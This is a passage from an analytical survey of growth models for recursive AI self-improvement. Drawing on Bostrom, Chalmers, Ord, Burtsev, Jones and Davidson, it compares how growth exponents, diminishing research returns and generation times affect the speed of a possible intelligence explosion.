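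Ord concludes that nobody can confirm or rule out an explosion from local measurements without strong assumptions about the form of the growth law. He would still count an elasticity above 1 as some evidence for an explosion. Forecasting a hard take-off is easier in one respect, because it requires knowing the growth law only between A₁ and A₂. But most of that range lies above any existing system, so forecasters still have to extrapolate from measurements of present systems.

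### Bostrom's recalcitrance

In Bostrom's equation, intelligence rises at a rate equal to optimization power divided by recalcitrance. To make predictions from it, one must specify how both quantities depend on the system's intelligence, I. Ben Hoffman's *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* works through three versions in which the system does all the work of improving itself, so that optimization power is proportional to I. If recalcitrance is constant, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, the rate of growth is proportional to I² and growth is singular. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to I, the two effects cancel and growth is linear. In general, if recalcitrance varies as I^s, the growth exponent p is 1 − s, so assuming a form for recalcitrance is the same as assuming a value of p.

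*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2022) quotes figures from an example of Bostrom's in which intelligence, I, doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. These figures assume that recalcitrance falls as 1/I, that outside researchers working alone would double the system's intelligence every 18 months, and that the system initially contributes as much effort as they do. The next table varies only the form of recalcitrance, with the same outside effort and starting rate of progress.

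| Recalcitrance | First doubling | Thousandfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| falls as 1/I | 7.5 months | 18 months |
| stays constant | 10.5 months | 13 years |
| rises in proportion to I | 15 months | 2,100 years |

The first doublings differ by only eight months, which noisy data could easily hide, but the thousandfold rises differ by two millennia.

Bostrom's evidence for falling recalcitrance was Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. If constant effort doubles a system's capacity, I, every 18 months, each doubling adds twice as many units as the one before for the same work, so the effort per unit falls as 1/I. Thorstad objects that the effort was not constant. Citing economic research on the semiconductor industry, he says the research effort needed for a doubling rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and concludes that recalcitrance was increasing.

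Bostrom defined recalcitrance as effort per unit of capability, so the conclusion that it rose depends on the unit. If the unit is a doubling of the transistor count, recalcitrance rose eighteenfold. But at one doubling every two years, transistor counts rose about three-million-fold over the period, so the effort per added transistor fell by a factor of more than 100,000.

Thorstad's stronger point is that transistor count is a poor measure of intelligence. The count on the best chips rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but he doubts that anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. If intelligence rises only with the logarithm of hardware, regular hardware doublings under constant effort would give linear growth in intelligence, and Bostrom's argument for falling recalcitrance would fail.

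Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, considers the case where recalcitrance rises instead, as it might if a system finds the easy improvements first and then has to search longer for each new one. If recalcitrance rises linearly, growth is linear and there is no intelligence explosion. Benthall does not consider this argument decisive, because it depends on the assumption that recalcitrance rises in this way.

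To find out how recalcitrance might behave, he looks at prediction, which he considers an essential part of intelligence. A system that predicts by Bayesian inference, which updates the probabilities of hypotheses as data arrive, can improve in four ways:

- It can calculate the updates more accurately, until they are perfect.
- It can calculate them faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
- It can start from better prior probabilities, though Benthall argues that it cannot choose these intelligently without data.
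- It can collect better data, which has no known limit but requires contact with the outside world.

The analysis doesn't justify his inference that a system can't achieve an explosion by rewriting its own software alone. A limit on accuracy or speed shows where improvement must stop, but not how far below the limit a human-level system would start or how quickly it could improve. Linear growth can also be fast. A system that added its own starting level of capability every hour would be a thousand times as capable after six weeks.

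### Returns to accumulated research

A growth law can also be derived from an assumption about how research increases capability. Let S be the total research done so far, and let A be the system's capability. Suppose that research accumulates at a rate equal to capability, dS/dt = A, and that capability depends on past research as A = S^a. If a is below 1, returns diminish, meaning that each further unit of research adds less capability than the last.

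Combining the two equations gives a power law with p = 2 − 1/a. If a is 1, growth is exponential. If a is 2/3, capability grows with the square of time, and if a is 1/2, it grows linearly. If a is 1/3, growth slows down even though the system does more research every year. In this model, even exponential growth is possible only if returns don't diminish at all, which seems unlikely for a field of research.

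This is a good reason to doubt that self-improvement leads automatically to an explosion. It is a weaker argument against a hard take-off, because mild diminishing returns don't change the crossing time much. If a is 0.9, growth is slower than exponential, and a thousandfold rise takes 11.5 units of time, compared with 6.9 if a is 1. If the exponential version is a hard take-off by a wide margin, the version with diminishing returns probably is too.

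The model also treats A = S as the case of constant returns, in which each discovery adds a fixed amount of capability. A discovery could instead raise capability by a fixed percentage, which also sounds like "no diminishing returns". For example, an algorithm that cuts the computing power needed for training by 10 per cent saves more in a large project than in a small one. If every unit of research brings the same percentage gain, A rises exponentially with S and dA/dt is proportional to A². Growth is then singular, with an asymptote at a finite time, whereas A = S gives exponential growth.

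Finally, the model leaves out hardware. Hoffman considers an AI that divides its effort between improving its software S and earning money to buy hardware H, with capability equal to S^α × H^β. Growth is exponential if α + β is 1 and singular if the sum is larger. If both exponents are 0.6, each input has diminishing returns on its own, but the two together make growth singular. However, this loop includes chip factories and customers, so it may take years, whereas a loop confined to software might take weeks.

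### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) restates Good's argument as a list of premises that an opponent can deny separately. One premise is that AI slightly above the best human level will lead to superintelligence, which he describes as at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. This premise depends on the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

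Suppose that people, at intelligence level A₀, can build a machine δ times as intelligent as they are, where δ is more than 1. According to the thesis, the machine is also at least δ times as good at design. People could build something at level δA₀, so the machine can build something at level δ²A₀, and the next machine can reach δ³A₀. After n generations, the level is at least δⁿA₀. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than a hundred times as intelligent as people.

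The proof does not specify how long each generation takes. Forty-nine generations would take 49 years at one a year, or seven weeks at one a day. Chalmers argues separately that generations would pass quickly because the machines would run on fast hardware, but he claims only that superintelligence would follow "within decades".

He considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. His example is a gain of 10 per cent that leads to a gain of 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Even with compounding, an endless series of such gains adds up to a total rise of only 21 per cent. Whether diminishing returns prevent superintelligence depends on how quickly they set in, as a calculation with a first gain of 10 per cent shows:

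| Each gain, compared with the last | Total rise, however long the process runs | Generations to a hundredfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| the same | unlimited | 49 |
| 1 per cent smaller | about 17,000-fold | 65 |
| 2 per cent smaller | about 130-fold | 144 |
| 5 per cent smaller | 7-fold | never |
| half as large | 1.21-fold | never |

The proportionality thesis holds only in the first row, but two of the other rows still reach a hundredfold rise. This supports Chalmers's reply that the thesis does not have to hold forever and that about 100 generations might be enough. He also replies that a modest gain in intelligence and a large gain in speed would together have some of the same effects as an explosion.

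Chalmers's positive evidence for the thesis is much weaker. He compares Turing with an average person and says that a relatively small difference in design ability separated someone who designed a computer from someone who designed nothing of importance. Thorstad points out that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful. It is not evidence that returns stay high through a long process of self-improvement. Chalmers also conflates intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but still unable to design a computer.

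Thorstad's main objection is that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. He thinks this is due to the problems themselves, so it would still happen if AI replaced human researchers. He argues that even a small decline in research productivity would become very large over many cycles. In the table, a 5 per cent decline does become very large but a 1 per cent decline does not, at least for a hundredfold rise. Neither philosopher estimates the rate of decline, so we cannot tell from their arguments which row is closest to the truth.

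Research productivity can fall while progress speeds up. If ideas become twice as hard to find but the AI does four times as much research, progress doubles. Whether AI labour grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas is an empirical question. Ord's warning about local evidence applies to both sides, since past diminishing returns cannot prove that returns will keep diminishing at the same rate.

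Thorstad also argues, regardless of the rate, that sustained growth of this kind is an extraordinary claim and that people should give it a very low probability until its defenders produce extraordinary evidence. This is a reason to think a hard take-off is unlikely, but it does not show that one is impossible, and Thorstad considers mere possibility too low a standard to be worth disputing.

### What a three-month lead is worth

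The growth exponent also determines how the leader's advantage changes in a race between two AI projects. Suppose both follow the same curve, with one always three months behind the other. Under exponential growth, the ratio of their capabilities stays constant. If capability doubles every year, the leader stays 19 per cent ahead.

With p = 2, a first doubling of one year and a lead of three months, the leader is only 13 per cent more capable than its rival when the leader's level is 1. Its advantage then grows, because the ratio of its capability to the rival's is 1 plus the lead divided by the time left before the leader's asymptote. The leader is twice as capable as its rival with three months left, 14 times as capable with a week left, and 92 times as capable with a day left. When the leader reaches its asymptote, the rival has only eight times the leader's starting capability.

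An exponent closer to 1 has a much smaller effect over the same range. If p is 1.2, the leader's advantage rises from 17 per cent at level 1 to 84 per cent after a thousandfold rise in capability. If p is 0.8, the advantage shrinks from 21 per cent to 5 per cent over that range, so the rival gradually catches up in relative terms but stays three months behind.

These figures assume that the projects do not learn from each other. Hoffman notes that if companies share or license their algorithms, anyone with enough money can assemble a leading system, which makes a single winner unlikely. An AI might also improve faster by trading with the rest of the economy than by working only on itself, and its progress would then depend partly on everyone else's. A project can most easily turn a lead into dominance when it can keep its improvements secret and those improvements are also the fastest way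 to make more.

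## How long each round of improvement takes

Under a growth law of the form dA/dt = f(A), every improvement speeds up research the moment someone finds it. In practice, people or AI systems design a change, train a system that includes it, test the result and deploy it, and only then can the new system help with the next change. Ord calls the time for one such cycle the generation time, a term he borrows from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

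Exponential growth is almost the same whether it happens continuously or in rounds. *Sustained Strong Recursion*, one of Yudkowsky's blog posts, describes an investor with 100,000 dollars in bonds who earns 5 per cent interest and reinvests 80 per cent of it. After ten years, the money reaches 149,182 dollars if it grows continuously at 4 per cent a year and 148,024 dollars, less than 1 per cent lower, if the investor reinvests once a year. When growth is faster than exponential, the gap can be infinite.

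### Rounds of fixed length

Suppose that A starts at 1 and follows dA/dt = A², with time in years. In the continuous model, A passes every finite level before the end of the first year. Now let the system improve in yearly rounds, each of which adds A²:

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + Aₙ².

A is 2 after one year, 6 after two, 42 after three, 1,806 after four and about 3.3 million after five. The number of digits roughly doubles each year, so growth is double-exponential, but A is finite at every date.

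No growth law can produce an asymptote if every round takes the same amount of time. Only finitely many rounds can finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so the total is finite. Even if each round adds e^A to A, so that A grows like a tower of exponentials that gets one level taller every round, A never becomes infinite. The same argument holds when rounds vary in length, provided that none is shorter than some fixed positive minimum.

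Crossing times are less sensitive to the length of a round. In the next table, each round lasts h years and adds hA² to A, so shorter rounds come closer to the continuous equation.

| Length of a round | Time for A to rise from 1 to 1,000 | Asymptote |
|---|---|---|
| one year | 4 years | none |
| one month | 17 months | none |
| one week | 58 weeks | none |
| no rounds (continuous) | just under 1 year | after 1 year |

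If each round takes a week, the asymptote disappears, but the thousandfold rise comes only about six weeks later than in the continuous equation. That equation is a good approximation while A grows by a small percentage in each round, but it fails once A doubles or triples in a round.

The approximation may already be poor for AI. Ho and colleagues estimated, with wide uncertainty, that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year. At that rate, efficiency would more than double in a six-month round.

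### Ord's singularity theorem

If rounds can become shorter without limit, an asymptote is possible again. Let Tₙ be the length of the nth round and let ΔAₙ be the capability that it adds. Ord proves that growth is singular if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total.
- The gains ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … add up to infinity.

He calls these the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about completing infinitely many steps, and the boundlessness condition.

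The proof has three cases. If the generation times add up to infinity, the system completes only finitely many rounds before any date, so A is finite at every date. If the gains have a finite sum, there is a fixed level that A never passes, however many rounds there are. If the generation times have a finite sum and the gains add up to infinity, infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period, and A passes any given level before that period ends.

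Generation times of 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on meet the Zeno condition, because they add up to 2. Times of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on don't, because their sum grows without limit, although very slowly. The borderline is the same as for f(A) in the continuous blow-up condition.

Ord gives two examples to show that neither condition can make up for the other. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A reaches 2 after one year, 8 after a year and a half and 2,048 after 22 months. Three months later it has 620 digits. The rounds take infinitely long in total, so growth is not singular. In the second, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is only slightly shorter, and adds just 1/n to A. Both conditions hold, so growth is singular.

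In the second example, though, the asymptote comes after about 100.6 years. A gains 10 units in nearly ten years and 100 units in 64 years, and it passes 1,000 less than two days before the asymptote. The thousandfold rise takes a century on the singular curve and 22 months on the other, so the theorem is of very little help in judging which is closer to a hard take-off.

Ord acknowledges that classifying models by what happens at infinity might not help with real processes, which stop earlier. He replies that such idealisations are often useful. Computer scientists, for instance, rely on a theory of machines with unlimited memory, although real computers have finite memory.

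According to the theorem, a curve has a vertical asymptote only if its slope goes to infinity in a finite time. Ord argues that larger improvements in each round can't cause this, but progressively shorter rounds can, even if every round adds the same amount.

Generation time differs from doubling time, which also depends on how much each round adds. Suppose that A starts at 2 and a system squares it every month. A doubles once in the first month, twice in the second, four times in the third and eight times in the fourth, so the average doubling time falls from a month to under four days and keeps falling towards zero. But the generation time stays at one month, so A has no vertical asymptote.

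### Solomonoff's and Moravec's models

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the mathematical theory of induction, built a model in 1985 in which the generation time shrinks. As Ord describes it, computer speed doubles at regular intervals as long as researchers keep working on it, and AI systems running on those computers take over the research. Each doubling of computer speed also doubles the speed of the researchers, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first takes two years, the next take one year, six months, three months and so on. After n doublings, 4 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) years have passed, so the asymptote comes at the end of the fourth year.

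If no round can take less than a month, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make the new chips, the first five doublings still take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. The sixth would have taken three weeks but now takes a month, as does every doubling after it, so growth continues at one doubling a month instead of reaching a singularity.

The floor hardly changes the time for the first thousandfold rise, which takes 51.5 months with it and 48 without. It takes effect after 46.5 months, when computers are 32 times as fast as at the start. From that point, a thousandfold rise takes ten months with the floor but would take about six weeks without it. If a hard take-off must happen within six months, the floor prevents one from there. A floor of one week would not, because the same rise would take about 13 weeks.

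Hans Moravec asked how quickly the machines have to speed up for the model to reach infinity. If the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, and the first round takes two years, the rounds add up to 3.3 years. This is shorter than in Solomonoff's version because the first few rounds shrink faster. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the rounds add up to infinity, so there is no asymptote, although the first million rounds take only 29 years. Moravec found the borderline at a speed-up of about n log(n) log(log(n)) and so on, just above linear.

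Both models leave out a great deal. Ord points out that chip-makers have needed more and more labour and capital to keep up the doublings, and that new chips take time to produce, especially when they need a new manufacturing method. Physical limits would end the process in any case.

### Overlapping improvements

One objection to models with rounds is that developers don't wait for one round to finish before starting another. A large developer has hundreds of projects under way and may have an improvement ready every day. If the improvements are small and frequent enough, progress looks continuous, which seems to justify the continuous equation and its asymptotes.

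Growth can be singular even when improvements arrive separately. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) replaces smooth progress with discrete improvements that arrive at random times. As a simple example, suppose A starts at 1, each improvement adds 1 to it, and the average wait for the next improvement is 1/A² years. The average waits are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, which add up to about 1.64 years, so A reaches infinity in a finite time. This agrees with Ord's theorem, because the waits shrink fast enough. But the example assumes that each improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next one.

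Overlap makes progress smoother without making any single improvement take effect sooner. Ord represents this with a delayed differential equation, in which the rate of progress depends on the capability of some time ago:

dA/dt = f(A(t − T)).

Take f(A) = A² again, with a delay T of one year and A equal to 1 up to the start. Improvements now arrive continuously, but A is only 2 after one year, 4.3 after two and 13 after three. A can't become infinite in any year, because its growth rate that year depends only on the previous year's values, which are all finite. An asymptote is possible only if T shrinks to zero quickly enough.

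The objection holds for crossing times when the delay is short compared with the time A takes to grow substantially, but it fails for asymptotes with any fixed delay. Since a hard take-off depends on crossing times, the length of the delay matters more than whether the model has an asymptote.

### Burtsev's threshold and speed limit

A model by Burtsev shows how a delay limits the speed of the feedback loop. His capability measure x rises as the cost of a fixed set of tasks falls. Progress is the product of a baseline research effort r, the ease of further progress f(x), which declines as x rises, and a boost from AI, which depends on the capability reached one delay τ ago:

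dx/dt = r f(x) e^Φ(x(t − τ)).

Here Φ is the size of the boost on a logarithmic scale. Suppose that a developer finds a trick that puts it slightly ahead of where it would otherwise have been. If ξ is this small lead, it changes at the rate

dξ/dt = −vσ ξ(t) + vg ξ(t − τ),

where v is the present speed of progress. The first term shrinks the lead because further progress gets harder, and σ is the proportional loss of research productivity for each unit of x. The last term enlarges the lead because better AI does more research, and g is the proportional gain in productivity that comes back after the delay. It counts only gains that survive the whole process, including failed tests and slow human review.

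Burtsev defines R as g/σ. To find the rate λ at which a lead grows, one substitutes ξ = e^(λt), which gives

λ + vσ = vg e^(−λτ).

If R is above 1, the right-hand side is larger than the left when λ is zero. As λ increases, the left side rises and the right side falls, so they meet at a positive λ, and the lead grows. If R is below 1, the lead fades. The threshold R = 1 doesn't depend on v or τ, so in this model hiring more researchers can speed up progress without making the feedback self-amplifying, and a long delay can slow a self-amplifying loop but can't stop it.

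The same equation limits how fast a lead can grow. Rearranged, it becomes e^(λτ) = vg/(λ + vσ). When λ is positive, the right-hand side is less than g/σ, which is R. Therefore

λ < ln R / τ.

A lead can multiply by at most R during each delay. If R is 2 and the delay is six months, the lead can at most double every six months, or quadruple every year, however fast research goes. With vσ equal to 1 per year, the lead grows by a factor of 1.7 a year. Making research ten times as fast raises this factor to 3.2, and making it 100 times as fast raises it to 3.9. The factor can exceed 4 only if developers shorten the delay or raise R.

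A loop just above the threshold is hard to notice. If R is 1.05 and vσ is again 1 per year, a lead takes about 21 years to double. Burtsev concludes that the speed of progress doesn't prove whether a loop is above or below the threshold, since progress can be slow above it and a large research effort alone can produce fast progress below it.

This limit applies to small leads, not to a take-off as a whole. In Burtsev's simulations, getting from AGI to superintelligence takes 72 years without feedback from AI. With a six-month delay and increasingly strong feedback, the time falls to 53 years, 12 years, 2.7 years and finally 0.45 years, or about five and a half months. Because the last of these times is shorter than the delay, all the help that AI gives to research during it comes from systems that had not yet reached the AGI level, and the improvements that lead to superintelligence were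 already under way when AGI was reached.

The feedback strengths in these simulations are illustrative, since no direct estimates exist, and the six-month delay is Burtsev's assumption about what is plausible. Even so, the case with the strongest feedback shows that a crossing can take less than one generation time.

### Generation times in practice

Ord gives order-of-magnitude estimates for several loops. Designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique used to print the most advanced chips, takes decades. Improving pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, takes months. Improving a scaffold, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools, can take seconds. Ord suggests it may be worth requiring leading developers to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and for reinforcement learning, a later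 stage in which a model practises on problems with checkable answers.

A loop that takes seconds doesn't by itself make an explosion likely. Ord expects short loops to run out of improvements quickly, because each covers only a small part of what makes AI better at research. Suppose a model rewrites its own scaffold every hour, and the first rewrite improves its performance by 40 per cent, the next by 20 per cent, the next by 10 per cent and so on. Within a day, performance has roughly doubled and almost stopped rising. It stays there until a new model arrives, so the pace of improvement over several years depends on how often new models arrive.

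If Burtsev's equation is extended to two loops running at once, the result depends on how strong the short loop is by itself. Suppose R totals 2. If all the feedback takes six months, a lead grows at most fourfold a year. If a quarter of the feedback returns within a day, the limit rises to about ninefold a year. But if the daily loop alone has an R of 1.1 and the six-month loop supplies the other 0.9, the lead can double every week. A modest increase in how much research the fast loop covers can therefore turn a process that takes years into one that takes weeks.

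In an interview with Rob Wiblin in July 2026, Ord said that recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, but that he finds one credible. He thinks growth could be really explosive if AI progress consists mainly of "hill climbing", in which developers make many small changes to existing designs and keep the ones that help. Short rounds of improvement are best suited to finding such changes. They would help much less if progress depended on rare new ideas.

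Pre-training is the best-studied source of delay, since developers usually train each major new model from scratch. In *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note published by Forethought, Tom Davidson tentatively concludes that retraining would slow but not stop a software intelligence explosion, a period of accelerating progress from better algorithms. More efficient algorithms can shorten training runs, so the generation time falls as the explosion proceeds.

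There is a cost to this, because a developer can use a doubling of efficiency to train an equally good model in half the time or a better model in the same time, but can't have the full benefit of both. Davidson estimated the delay with a spreadsheet model:

| First training run | Effect of retraining | Duration of the explosion, except with very extreme assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days | about three times as long | more than 10 months |
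| 30 days | about twice as long | more than 7 months |

His theoretical analysis predicted a smaller slowdown. It assumes that training runs become shorter as the explosion approaches, so they are already very short when the spreadsheet begins.

By these estimates, retraining would make a software explosion too slow for a six-month limit in nearly all cases, but not for a one-year limit. If AI systems could make most of their gains without retraining, the delay would matter less.

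Ord discusses the same mechanism, citing an earlier analysis by Daniel Eth and Davidson. If each generation of AI could shorten the training of the next indefinitely, and by enough to meet the Zeno condition, growth would be singular. Eth and Davidson don't claim that this is possible, and Ord expects training time to reach a minimum.

### The phases of an explosion

From these considerations Ord derives a sequence of four phases. He assumes that each round raises capability by a constant percentage and that the generation time has a minimum:

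1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at human speed.
2. AI does more and more of it, so rounds become shorter and growth is super-exponential.
3. The generation time reaches its minimum, and capability grows exponentially at machine speed.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling and levels off.

Suppose that each round raises capability by 20 per cent and takes 26 weeks while people do the research. Capability then grows by 44 per cent a year. As AI takes over, each round takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, down to a minimum of one week. The speed-up lasts 31 rounds, or 4.8 years, during which capability rises 285-fold. If rounds could keep getting shorter, capability would grow without limit within another ten weeks. With the one-week minimum, it instead grows by 20 per cent a week, or about 13,000-fold a year.

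A singular curve fitted to the speed-up would match the data well almost until the rounds stopped getting shorter, but its predictions for the following months would be wrong.

Whether this counts as a hard take-off depends on when AI reaches human level. If that happens at the end of the speed-up, a further thousandfold rise takes 38 rounds. With a minimum of one week per round, that is 38 weeks, which exceeds a six-month limit. With a minimum of half a week, it is 19 weeks, and the take-off would be hard. If AI reaches human level at the beginning of the speed-up, the thousandfold rise takes 4.9 years with a one-week minimum.

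The sequence also depends on how much each round adds. Ord finds a constant percentage plausible, but if each round added a constant amount, growth at the minimum generation time would be linear. In the example, if each round after the speed-up added only as much as the first machine-speed round (20 per cent of the level at that point), a thousandfold rise would take 4,995 weeks, or 96 years, instead of 38 weeks.

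## Diminishing returns to research and coupled feedback loops

The economic literature on recursive self-improvement began in 2017, when *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, re-examined Good's claim. According to *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, the 2017 model has a machine's capability grow at a rate that depends on its current capability, with one parameter for the returns. This is the power law dA/dt = kA^p again. The exponent p combines two opposing effects. A more capable machine does more research, but each discovery leaves fewer easy ones to make.

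### Jones's equation

Charles Jones had already published an equation that describes these forces separately. His 1995 model of how ideas accumulate in an economy has the form

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β).

In models of AI, A usually stands for algorithmic efficiency, L is the number of researchers and δ scales the rate of progress. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 52 per cent, because some of them repeat each other's work or spend time coordinating.

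The exponent β allows for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.3 and the number of researchers stays the same, the percentage growth rate of A falls by 19 per cent each time A doubles. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of easy gains that AI research has already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

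With a fixed number of researchers, A keeps rising, but more slowly than any exponential. For A to grow exponentially, the research workforce must grow too. If L grows by n per cent a year, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times n per cent. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.3, a workforce that grows by 10 per cent a year makes A grow by 20 per cent a year. According to Ord, Jones suggested that technology had allowed the population to grow exponentially, and that this growth kept technology advancing exponentially.

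The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r, the number of times A doubles for each doubling of research effort. Adding up all the progress since the start gives

A^β = A₀^β + βδ ∫ L^λ dt.

Once A is far above its starting level A₀, that first term hardly matters. Doubling L throughout then multiplies A^β by 2^λ, and so multiplies A by 2^(λ/β). In the example r is 2, so doubling research effort eventually quadruples efficiency.

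### AI labour in place of people

Now suppose that AI does all the research. The amount of AI labour is the available computing power, C, times algorithmic efficiency, A. Putting L = CA into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β).

If computing power stays fixed, this is the power law with growth exponent p = 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates when p exceeds 1, which happens exactly when λ exceeds β, or equivalently when r exceeds 1.

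The parameter r is the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the amount of AI labour. If r is above 1, the extra labour is more than enough for the next doubling of research effort, but if r is below 1, there is too little and growth slows.

The literature uses the letter r for two quantities in this derivation. Economists usually mean λ/β, as here, but Ord defines r as 1 + λ − β, which is the growth exponent p. Both equal 1 at the threshold, so confusing them doesn't change whether growth accelerates. It does change how quickly, because the two are connected by

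p = 1 + β(r − 1).

The next table shows three cases in which r is 2. The first doubling of efficiency always takes a year.

| λ | β | Returns to research, r | Growth exponent, p | Thousandfold rise | Asymptote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 | 1.1 | 7.5 years | after 14.9 years |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 2 | 1.3 | 4.7 years | after 5.3 years |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 3.3 years | after 3.4 years |

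A reader who took "r = 2" as a growth exponent of 2 would expect the asymptote after two years, which is too early in every row. In Burtsev's equation, r has a third meaning, the baseline research effort.

An estimate of r alone therefore shows whether growth would accelerate but doesn't give a crossing time. But r is easier to estimate. Tadepalli points out that a level of technology has no natural unit, and that changing the unit changes exponents such as λ and β, or at least the values that fit the data, but doesn't change the returns.

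### Loop strengths on a graph

Jones's equation assumes that λ and β are constant and that AI affects research only by adding labour. Cunningham and colleagues drop both assumptions. They draw each model as a graph. An arrow from one quantity to another means that the first helps produce the second, and each arrow has an elasticity.

Their baseline model has two loops. In one, the level of efficiency directly makes further improvements easier or harder. In the other, which they call the core feedback loop, greater efficiency raises AI capability, which in turn speeds up improvements in efficiency. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it, because each step multiplies the change it receives. The strengths of the two loops add together because both affect the same rate of improvement. If the total exceeds 1, progress accelerates even without growth in outside inputs.

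Suppose a 1 per cent rise in efficiency raises capability by 1.5 per cent, and a 1 per cent rise in capability speeds up improvements by 0.3 per cent. The strength of the core loop is then 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.45. If the direct loop has a strength of 0.4, the total is 0.85 and growth slows. If better AI research tools raise the 0.3 to 0.5, the core loop strengthens to 0.75, the total becomes 1.15 and growth speeds up.

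Jones's equation with AI labour is a special case. The direct loop has strength 1 − β and the loop through AI labour has strength λ, so the total is 1 + λ − β, or p. Cunningham and colleagues also rearrange the condition by dividing the strength of the core loop by 1 minus the strength of the direct loop, which in this case gives λ/β, or r. In the numerical example, p is 1.15 and r is 0.75/0.6 = 1.25, so both exceed 1.

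In another version of the graph, Cunningham and colleagues split capability into a narrow kind, which improves algorithms, and a broad kind, which produces goods and services. Whether algorithmic efficiency accelerates depends only on the narrow kind. For broad capability to accelerate as well, the total must stay above 1 after adjusting for changes in how strongly efficiency raises broad capability. If the total is 1.15 but that effect weakens by 0.2 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in efficiency, the figure for broad capability is 1.15 − 0.2 = 0.95. Algorithmic efficiency would then grow at a rising percentage rate while the growth of broad capability slowed.

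### Why full automation is not enough

In Jones's equation, an AI that could design its successors isn't sufficient for an explosion, although Good treated it as such. Full automation replaces L with AI labour but doesn't change β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.75, then r is 0.8 and p is 0.85, so growth would be slower than exponential even if AI did all the research.

Automation could nevertheless make progress much faster for a while. Suppose that efficiency is doubling once a year when AI takes over all the research and supplies 100 times as much labour as before. Progress immediately becomes 16 times as fast, and the first doubling takes 24 days. Later doublings take longer, and the tenth takes 62 days. Efficiency rises a thousandfold in about 13 months. With 1,000 times as much labour, that rise would take about 14 weeks.

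If the time limit is six months and AI reaches human level at the takeover, the second case is a hard take-off, even though the growth rate falls throughout. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) allows for this by defining an intelligence explosion as fast progress, whether or not it keeps accelerating. A proof that r is below 1 would rule out self-sustaining acceleration, but ruling out a hard take-off would also require a limit on the initial jump.

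Growth can accelerate even if AI automates only some research tasks. If AI does a share s of the tasks and research effort takes the Cobb–Douglas form L^(1−s) × (CA)^s, the growth exponent is 1 + sλ − β, which exceeds 1 when s is greater than 1/r. If r is 2, automating just over half of the tasks is enough. If r is 0.8, the required share is 125 per cent, so even full automation is not enough. The formula assumes that extra work on some tasks can partly make up for a shortage of work on others, which may not hold for AI research.

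### Several loops at once

Software research is only one of the loops that could drive AI progress. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes three of them, each with its own delay:

- In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, data and training methods. The main delay is the roughly three months needed to train a new leading model.
- In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips. Factories can begin to make a new design within weeks, but producing as many chips as already exist might take about a year.
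- In the chip production loop, robots build more chip factories and run them. A new factory takes years to build.

The authors expect AI to take over these activities in the order listed, with earlier loops still running when later ones start. Better chips could therefore revive software progress that had slowed, for instance by allowing new software suited to them. Because of the delays, an explosion that needed new factories would also be less sudden than one from software alone.

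More capable AI also raises economic output, and some of the additional output pays for more computing power and research, which improve AI further. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines economic feedback of this kind with technological feedback in one model. The model has a network of research sectors, and progress in one sector can make research in another more productive. Growth is explosive if the two kinds of feedback together overcome diminishing returns.

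To test for this, the model uses a matrix, a grid of numbers in which each entry shows how strongly one stock speeds up the growth of another. A simplified example has only two stocks, software and chip quality:

| | Effect of 1 per cent better software | Effect of 1 per cent better chips |
|---|---|---|
| Rate at which software improves | up 0.7 per cent | up 0.4 per cent |
| Rate at which chips improve | up 0.4 per cent | up 0.7 per cent |

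If chip quality stays fixed, software improves at a rate proportional to its quality raised to the power 0.7, so it grows more slowly than an exponential. The same is true of chips if software stays fixed. But if both improve by 1 per cent, each then improves 1.1 per cent faster, with 0.7 coming from its own improvement and 0.4 from the other's. The exponent for the two together is therefore 1.1, which makes their growth faster than exponential.

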